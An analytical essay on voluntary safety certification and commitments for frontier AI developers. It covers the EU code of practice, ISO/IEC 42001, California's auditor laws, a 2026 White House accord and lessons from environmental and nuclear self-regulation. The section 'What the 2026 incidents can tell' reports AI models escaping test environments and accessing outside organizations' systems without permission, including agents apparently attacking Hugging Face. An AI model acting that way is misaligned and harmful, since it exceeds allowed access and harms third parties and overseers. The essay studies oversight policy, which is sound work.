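Each company sets its own threshold for the promise not to deploy, much as a factory certified under ISO 14001 chooses its own targets. Suppose one developer's limit is a model that gives a novice any real help in making a biological weapon, and another's is a model that could guide the novice through every step. Both keep the promise if they publish and observe their limits, though the second has promised much less. The governments did not appoint an inspector or set a penalty, and a company could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would create risk.

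### The EU code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is only partly voluntary. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and signing the code is one way for a company to show that it is meeting them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires a safety framework, risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and, in most cases, evaluation by independent evaluators from outside the company.

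The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the law.

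Meta did not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected that other parts would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta has signed all three sets of promises that carry no penalty and refused the one backed by a regulator. It may have been unwilling to make promises that would be enforced. But Meta was also releasing model weights publicly at the time, which made some duties harder to meet, and it would have objected to the copyright chapter even if it had accepted the safety rules. xAI's partial signature is easier to interpret because it separates safety from copyright.

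### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO published its standard for AI management systems in December 2023. It works like ISO 14001, except that an organization assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems instead of its effects on the environment.

Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for some of their products. Companies apply one by one, so there is no list of those that declined. As with ISO 14001, the main reward for getting a certificate is reassuring customers, such as a bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier. A company that fails an audit and does not fix the problem can lose its certificate.

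Each certificate covers a stated scope. Amazon's first one covered four services, including the one through which customers use other companies' models. The auditor examines how an organization manages AI but does not limit how capable its models may be. A developer could hold a valid certificate and release a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, if the developer had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures in accepting it.

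### California's laws on auditors

SB 813 began as a plan to certify AI models. Under a March 2025 draft, California's attorney general would have designated private organizations to do this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) says developers would have received civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. A digest of the early bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a narrower protection, a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under that presumption, a person injured by a certified model could still have sued, but would have had to overcome the court's assumption that the developer had been careful. The certifying organization could also have withdrawn a model's certificate.

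That protection would have been a large reward, and one that a careless developer would want. Its value to the public would have depended almost entirely on how strict the private certifiers were, and they would have had the same reason to be lenient that ISO 14001 auditors have.

The legislature dropped both the certificates and the presumption. It also dropped a state commission on AI safety that a later draft would have created. A draft that the California State Assembly analyzed contained an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed minimum legal requirements, but the final law does not mention one.

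Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, can assess AI risks and are free of control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing organizations that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or let their own cybersecurity lapse.

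The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework and the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. Under the law, no developer has to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to operate in California. Failing to meet a standard set under the law does not by itself make a developer liable.

A developer that is audited gets little in return. If someone sues it over harm caused by its AI system, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording refers only to whether the developer was audited, so a court would have to decide how much passing or failing matters. The state also says it does not endorse any AI system.

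The audits defined in the law assess controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an auditor could check whether a company follows its framework. But the company writes the framework, so the audit would be easier to pass if the company committed to less.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. It requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct this kind of audit without registering.

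An auditor may not examine its own work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to affect its judgement, though it may accept reasonable pay from the company it audits. SB 813 also prohibits a verification organization's fee from depending on its findings. AB 1405 also bars an auditing firm from assigning anyone to an audit who worked on the matter for the audited company in the previous 12 months.

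The restriction on auditors going to work for the companies they audit became weaker. Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore give it a favourable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

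The auditor must report whether the company followed its own safety rules, and describe any deficiencies, possible remedies, and evidence the auditor could not get. The auditor has to give this report to the company, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the violation. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their own profession's standards.

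No developer could have joined anything under these laws by December 2026. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, and the agency then has a year to publish its requirements. For up to a year after that, designated verification organizations could operate in California alongside unregistered auditors selling similar services.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It came after a series of safety failures at AI companies.

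The companies promised four layers of control, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. First, each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with controls to stop them from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to systems. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. Fourth, a board committee will receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes the problems.

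These promises are more specific about oversight than those of 2023, and they include an outside check, which the earlier ones mostly lacked. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor, so a company that hired two consultants for a week would have an external auditor, and so would one that hired a team of 30 engineers for six months.

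The accord sets no penalty and offers no explicit reward beyond public confidence. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. A signatory could have had good reasons to sign whether it wanted regulation or wanted to avoid it.

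Microsoft and Amazon had signed every earlier set of promises but were not among the six signatories. Neither Basu nor IANS reports whether the White House invited them.

On 3 December 2026 the signatories met administration officials and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to announce by the end of December how they would put the controls in place. The wording on board committees was softer, since companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January. The newspaper lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

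Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. They had therefore agreed to hire auditors within four weeks, though they had no agreed standard for the audits. The first audits will probably vary a lot in depth, but they might still be useful because they would give the companies and auditors some experience to draw on when writing a standard.

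### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every answer, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company's score is the share of the 30 questions for which it had published enough evidence.

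| Signed in | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The study's text gives Adobe a score of 36.7%, but its averages for the September signatories and for all 16 companies are correct only if Adobe scored 50%, so the table uses that figure.

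Early signatories scored much higher than later ones. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues think the early group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum got the six highest scores. The two findings largely overlap, because the early signatories, who signed in July, were those six companies plus Inflection. Inflection scored below the September average, which suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early, though one company is weak evidence.

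The scoring was fairly rough. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the answers. If each had awarded points at random at the study's average rate, they would have agreed on about 50%, so their agreement was about halfway between chance and full agreement. They attribute many of the disagreements to vaguely worded commitments. For example, it is hard to decide whether a company has "advanced privacy".

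Companies could also score points without doing anything. Four of the 30 questions concern marking AI-generated images and sound, and a company that made no such models generally got all four points, which added 13 percentage points to its score. Apple made such models and got none of the four points. If it had made only text models, its score would have doubled to 27%.

In other cases the study may be too harsh, because it gives no credit for work a company doesn't disclose. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish something. A company might protect its model weights very well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights, and the average was 17%. (The body of the study gives 22.9%, but the average could be at most 21%, because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7%.) Still, OpenAI,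 Anthropic and Microsoft each published evidence on two of the three questions about security, so the need for secrecy does not fully explain the zeros.

Companies scored lowest on the questions where outsiders would have learned the most. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose tests covered all the dangers named in the commitments. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

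MIT Technology Review had done a simpler check in 2024, asking the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year. Six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found more progress on testing models and marking AI-generated content than on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

### Grades for safety frameworks

The frameworks that companies published after Seoul are easier to grade, because anyone can read them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

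The most common gaps included missing numerical limits on risk and missing thresholds at which a company would pause development. Both are close to the main promises the companies made in Seoul, so many seem to have kept their promise to publish a framework better than their promise about what it would contain. But the criteria go beyond the Seoul commitments, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. The scores also measure the content of the frameworks, not how well companies follow them.

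The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies' conduct as well as their documents in its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers consider evidence including published safety tests, whistleblowing policies and research. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+. The institute wants stricter rules and may grade harshly, but this would affect the level of the grades more than the order of the companies.

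None of these gradings compares the same company before and after it joined a program, so none can show whether joining changed anything. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, so something OpenAI did in February 2023 could count toward a promise it made in July. Apple's actions could count from up to 18 months before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months of making a commitment, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

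Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, but a proper comparison would also need companies that did not sign. The Index includes DeepSeek, which signed none of the four sets of promises, and grades it much lower than Anthropic or OpenAI. But DeepSeek differs from them in many other ways, including the country it operates in, so its lower grade is very weak evidence of the effect of signing.

### Promises that changed

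A company can lower its own standard and then meet it. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to say it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. xAI published a draft framework in time for the February 2025 summit, missed its own May deadline for revising it, and published the revision in August.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and the new version dropped it. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

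The old pledge may have been unwise, since a company that pauses alone could fall behind less careful ones, but that was equally true when Anthropic made it. The change also removed the commitment that would have been hardest to keep, at a time when more capable models made it more likely that the company would have to act on it. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which outsiders can at least read and criticize.

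Seven months later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, according to ANI.

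An evaluator who works inside a company could learn things that are not in any published document, such as whether engineers skipped a test before a release. How much this helps depends on what the evaluator may see, whether the company can end the arrangement, and whether the evaluator can publish an unfavourable finding without the company's permission. The accord that both companies signed 17 days later requires an outside auditor or evaluator but lets each company decide all three.

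## What the record predicts for voluntary certification of frontier AI developers

Nobody yet offers frontier AI developers a demanding safety certificate. California may come closest. Governor Newsom signed an order on 18 September 2026 that gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Until developers decide whether to seek such a certificate, the environmental programs are the best evidence on who would join and whether they would improve.

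Those programs differed in what they offered, whom they admitted, what happened to firms that fell short, who checked compliance, what outsiders could measure, and whether a regulator backed them.

### Rewards that careless developers can use

Programs seem to attract poor performers when firms can get the rewards without improving, as with Sustainable Slopes, and better performers when the rewards mainly suit firms that have already improved, as with Climate Challenge. This pattern is based on only a few programs in different industries.

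California's legal reward would suit a careless developer fairly well. Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour if someone sues over harm from a model. Fathom (2026), which promotes laws of this kind, says verified companies would earn "a trusted seal of approval and evidentiary support" in lawsuits.

Legal protection is worth most to a company that expects lawsuits. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and reduces the damages a developer expects to pay by 5%. A developer that expects to pay $10 million saves only $500,000 and should skip the audit. One that expects to pay $200 million saves $10 million and should get it.

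Commercial rewards could favour careful developers instead. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on a developer's AI model and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for access to a safer model, so the developer earns back part of what it spends on safety. This result is theoretical, and in practice customers would need to know which models are safer. A certificate could help them, but only if unsafe developers could not get it.

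SB 813 also offers a small reward for past work. The state must let companies reuse audits they have already had for similar purposes, and Mondaq gives ISO/IEC 42001 audits as an example. This resembles the credit that Climate Challenge offered for earlier cuts, but it favours developers with well-documented procedures, who may not have the safest models.

### Entry screens and sanctions

Performance Track screened applicants strictly, and its few members were mostly good performers. None of the AI schemes screens developers this way. Any organization can apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and California will screen auditors but not the developers that hire them.

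A good screen would be hard to write. The EPA could look up whether a plant had broken environmental law, but governments have only recently begun to pass laws on frontier AI, so a clean legal record is weak evidence about a developer. Test results would be better evidence if every developer took the same tests.

The evidence on sanctions comes mainly from Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade associations, in which the programs that had expelled members avoided adverse selection. In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, also puts sanctions first among the conditions for success, ahead of impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. He says effective programs discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

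AI governance researchers have drawn similar lessons from research on environmental and quality standards. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) argue that applicants that fail an assessment should lose customers or reputation. Otherwise, firms may adopt the certificate as a symbol without changing their practices. They also warn that firms that meet the criteria may not apply if the assessment is too burdensome.

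By this standard, the White House accord is weak because it has no penalty. California's laws are not much stronger. A developer does not have to publish a bad audit report, so it could fail an audit without its customers finding out.

### Outside checks

Outside audits had better results in American studies of ISO 14001 than they did in Responsible Care. In both programs, the auditors checked management procedures rather than pollution.

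Cihon and colleagues are more optimistic about ISO 14001. They point out that certified firms are more likely to have environmental management practices, and that firms with these practices perform better. Both could be true even if certification changed nothing, because firms that already had good practices might get certified to advertise those practices.

Their advice on how to audit is more useful. They recommend that independent assessors reassess often and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. This matters for AI because outsiders can't see how thoroughly a developer tested a model before releasing it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI and rates industry self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest, partly because some technical evidence means little unless a trusted outsider verifies it.

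The accord lets a company choose its own auditor, and even a conscientious auditor may hesitate to upset a client. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

In November 2026, a panel of four experts advised California to license auditors and to consider having state officials assign them to developers. Assignment would remove an auditor's main reason to please the company. The experiment on factory audits in India suggests that changing auditors' incentives can lead them to report more honestly, so assignment may be the panel's most valuable proposal for audit quality.

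### Public performance data

Outsiders could follow chemical firms' emissions through the TRI, whether or not the firms had joined a program. There is no equivalent for AI. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). California does require developers to report certain critical safety incidents (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The state's experts want to expand this reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

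Faster reports would be useful, but they would still cover only failures. The TRI also records routine emissions at plants where nothing has gone wrong. To compare developers in the same way, researchers would need regular results from the same tests on every developer's models.

### An active regulator

Both American and Mexican plants seemed to value environmental certificates more when regulators were watching. The EU's code of practice comes closest to this condition among the AI schemes, because the AI Office can enforce the law behind it. The White House accord creates no legal duties. California's experts recommended that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, but these proposals are not law, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*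 (2026).

The prospect of such a law could still lead developers to join. As with Climate Challenge, a developer might join now to argue that a new law is unnecessary. It might also want a head start on audits it expects to become compulsory.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes that law set the minimum, standards spell it out, and certifiers check whether companies meet the standards. Under this arrangement, a certificate would be most useful for showing that a developer did more than the law required. The paper also reports that Connecticut approved a pilot program for verification organizations in June.

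### Two predictions about who certifies first

One prediction is that the developers most exposed to blame will certify first, for protection. They are the most likely to face lawsuits and hostile questions from regulators, so they gain the most from showing that an outsider checked them. Responsible Care's members were bigger and dirtier than other chemical firms, and Mexican plants that were fined sought certificates soon afterward. Weaker developers may also have more to learn from an auditor. If the audit report stays private and the developer chooses the auditor, even a careless company risks little by applying.

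The rival prediction is that the most careful developers will certify first, to stand out. They have already done much of the work, so an audit costs them less and is less likely to reveal something embarrassing. An auditor in California will have to record any deficiencies and keep the report for ten years, and a careless developer might worry that an injured person's lawyer would obtain it. Business customers who trust the certificate could also reward careful developers.

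Some writers on AI consider the second outcome a real danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that every frontier developer should undergo rigorous assessment, "not merely the most safety-conscious". It warns that some developers may gain a short-term advantage by cutting corners, and that others have few business customers who would demand an audit. It gives Safe Superintelligence as an example of a company that does not prioritize selling to businesses.

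*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in insurance, where anxious people buy coverage and overconfident people go without, so the insured can be less risky than the uninsured. The paper cautions that this may not apply to firms. If it does, the overconfident developers that most need a check would not seek voluntary AI certification.

For the accord and similar schemes, the first prediction seems more likely, because a careless company can sign without giving up much. A certificate that required published test results and could be publicly revoked would favour careful developers. But other developers could more easily refuse it, especially if their customers did not ask for it.

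The two predictions also overlap. A large developer has more staff to work on safety and more to lose from a scandal, so it could be both unusually careful and unusually exposed. Studies of chemical firms could compare large clean firms with large dirty ones, but there may be too few frontier developers to do the same.

### What the 2026 incidents can tell

In 2026, AI models got into systems outside their test environments, which gives a first chance to compare the predictions with events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists disclosures by three of the accord's six signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also reported that models had reached beyond their test environments. The article mentions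 no such incident at the other three signatories, Google, xAI and Nvidia.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that chief executives of leading AI companies committed to outside audits after these attacks. This timing fits the idea that companies seek protection after bad publicity. California's attorney general then sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, which gave the company another reason to want protection.

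But the companies' earlier behaviour fits the other prediction just as well. Well before the incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had scored highest on keeping their 2023 promises. All three had signed every earlier set of promises, so they would probably have signed the accord without the incidents.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of carelessness. Suppose two developers' models each break out of one test in every 2,500. The first developer runs 10,000 hacking tests, reads all the records and finds about four incidents. The second runs 1,000 tests, reads a tenth of the records and will almost certainly find none. The first looks worse, although its models are equally safe and it checked more thoroughly. King and Lenox had the same concern about Responsible Care's members, which may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully.

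The date of a count matters too. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases on 30 July, from tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so a count in early July would have missed all three. A developer may also learn of a case late. On 16 July, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. If the agents had attacked a company that didn't notice, the public might never have learned of the attack.

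These problems would also affect an entry screen based on incidents. A rule that excluded any developer whose models had accessed outside systems in the past year would have shut out Anthropic, which reported its cases, and admitted a developer that never looked for such cases. The rule would give developers a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

### How the nuclear industry policed itself

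Like Responsible Care, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a model for an industry in which one company's accident can harm the rest. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They had realized that they were "hostages of each other" (quoted in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant has belonged to INPO since it began, so no utility could stay out and leave the hard work to its competitors. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) counts 27 members and describes how INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other utilities. The team compares the plant with standards that often exceed the law, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. INPO later checks that the utility has fixed any problems.

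If a utility does not respond, INPO can take the matter to its chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which it had never done as of 2007. Suspension would be costly because the industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, requires INPO membership. NEIL also reads INPO's evaluations. James Ellis lists insurance rates, grades and pressure from other utilities among the reasons INPO works.

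INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, unlike the TRI. That may make plant managers more candid, but it leaves the public unable to see which plants did badly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes up for some of this secrecy, because it inspects plants itself and can revoke their licences. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Another time, INPO forced out a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

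INPO had less influence at first. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged it in its first five years. A review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

Nuclear plants improved greatly after INPO's founding. The typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, but by 2007 most plants had none. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures, and because every operator belonged, there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC and the utilities also had their own reasons to prevent another accident. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) reports an INPO executive's statement that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

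INPO's record also includes a serious failure at a member's plant, Davis-Besse, where the reactor vessel was found in 2002 to have deteriorated badly. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, which more than two decades of membership had not prevented.

King and Lenox gave three reasons why INPO might have succeeded where Responsible Care did not: it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish those that fell short. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete fiercely, and no American agency has the NRC's powers over them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the Frontier Model Forum as the beginnings of an INPO but says it has "a very long way to go".

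A real counterpart to INPO would also need far more staff than a few auditing contracts would pay for. INPO's budget was $81.6 million in 2007, about $3 million per member. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) puts its current staff at 300, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry. A total of about 360 people would give eight AI developers 45 evaluators each.

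INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors belongs to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Some are still designing their reactors and say it is too early to commit, so they may join later. But they are also less convinced than the utilities that INPO is worth the trouble. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce inspections at power plants, and its chair justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Reducing inspections is risky if the threat of a strict regulator helped create that culture.

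The White House commission on the 2010 BP oil spill considered recommending a counterpart to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The same condition would make sense for voluntary AI certification.

### Differences between factories and AI developers

Differences between the industries make it risky to apply the environmental findings to AI at all. Some AI schemes include nearly every large developer. Of the 11 best-known developers, only DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, and a single company from another country is a poor comparison group. When almost everyone joins, it is more useful to ask how much each company does after joining.

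AI models also change much faster than factories. A chemical plant may use the same equipment for decades, so an audit of it stays useful for years. An AI company could release several new models before a three-year certificate expires. Cihon and colleagues suggest building certificates around lasting requirements, such as training for developers, and updating the technical requirements as AI changes. That would keep a certificate current, but meeting the lasting requirements is little evidence of whether the newest model is dangerous.

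The worst AI accidents would be rare and severe, like nuclear accidents. Chemical accidents were too rare for researchers to tell whether Responsible Care's audits prevented any. Researchers studying catastrophic AI accidents would have even fewer cases, and waiting for more would be unacceptable.

Companies may also be worse at managing a danger they have never experienced. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says older firms in industries that have had catastrophes tend to manage such risks better. AI start-ups may worry more about running out of money or falling behind a competitor than about a disaster that might never happen. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents because managers clearly remembered Bhopal, so a similar program could do less for AI developers before a comparable disaster.

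With severe risks, the least careful developer may matter more than the average one. A pollution program that gets half the plants in a region to cut emissions by 10% makes the air cleaner even if the others do nothing, but safety improvements at seven AI developers do not prevent a catastrophe caused by an eighth. Even well-meaning developers add to this risk when each decides alone whether a model is safe. If each of eight developers had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model by mistake, the chance of at least one such release would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A certificate that attracts only careful developers could therefore be accurate and still leave most of the danger in place.

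### What eight developers could show

Suppose eight developers are eligible for a certificate, four get one, and researchers have already ranked all eight by how careful they are. If certification had nothing to do with care, every group of four would be equally likely to certify. There are 70 such groups, so the chance that the four most careful developers would certify is 1/70, or 1.4%. If those four do certify, 1.4% is the one-sided p-value from an exact permutation test.

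| Developers that certify, out of eight | Possible groups | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 1.4% |
| 3 or 5 | 56 | 1.8% |
| 2 or 6 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 1 or 7 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 100% |

If seven developers certify and only the least careful one stays out, the result fits the prediction perfectly, but it would still occur by chance one time in eight, a p-value of 12.5%. Researchers usually require 5% or less. If most developers certify, it could therefore be impossible to show statistically that more careful developers are more likely to join.

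Even if four developers certify and four don't, the pattern has to be almost perfect to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the three most careful developers certify along with the sixth most careful, 4 of the 70 possible groups of four have an average rank at least as good, so the p-value is 5.7%. Testing both predictions at once doubles the smallest possible p-value from 1.4% to 2.9%.

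The same arithmetic limits what researchers can learn about the effect of certification. If four developers certify, the p-value can reach 1.4% only if all four then improve more than every developer that did not certify. Even then, researchers could not tell whether certification caused the improvement or whether developers already likely to improve had chosen to certify. Testing more models from each company makes the measurements more precise but does not increase the number of companies researchers can compare.

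Researchers can answer some questions by comparing individual evaluations rather than whole companies. If California assigned auditors, it could choose them by lottery for half of each developer's evaluations and let the developer choose for the other half. Researchers could then see whether auditors find fewer problems when the developer picks them. Eight developers with ten evaluations each would provide 80 evaluations to compare. This would test the effect of how auditors are chosen, but not the effect of certification as a whole.

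The first outside audits under the accord offer an earlier test of why companies joined. A company that mainly wants protection should prefer a short audit and a private report, while one that wants to stand out should be more willing to give its auditor time and access and let the auditor publish the findings. With six companies the evidence would only be suggestive, but we would learn more about their motives from the audit contracts than from the fact that they signed the accord.

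### What to measure before anyone enrols

Researchers would need a record of each developer from before it joined, preferably from before the program was announced. Otherwise, a developer could credit the program with earlier work, as companies did in 33/50. The table lists the most important measurements.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every eligible developer, and which ones were invited, applied, failed or withdrew | Responsible Care's missing membership lists hid who might have left to avoid an audit |
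| Results of the same safety tests on every developer's models, run by outsiders | Shows whether careful developers join, and provides a baseline for measuring improvement |
| Incidents, the number of tests run, the share of records reviewed, and the dates of discovery and disclosure | Separates unsafe models from careful reporting |
| Lawsuits, investigations, press coverage and the share of sales to businesses | Shows how much each developer needs protection or wants to reassure customers |
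| Existing safety staff, procedures and public promises | Shows what a developer was already doing |
| The date each developer began preparing for an audit | Improvement may begin years before the certificate, as it could have in Responsible Care |

Researchers would need more than one baseline measurement to know how fast each developer was already improving. AI models change so quickly that outsiders would probably have to repeat the tests every few months, using some questions that developers have not seen.

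Developers that plan to stay out of certification have little reason to supply this information, so comparing AI developers would probably require a law like the one that created the TRI.
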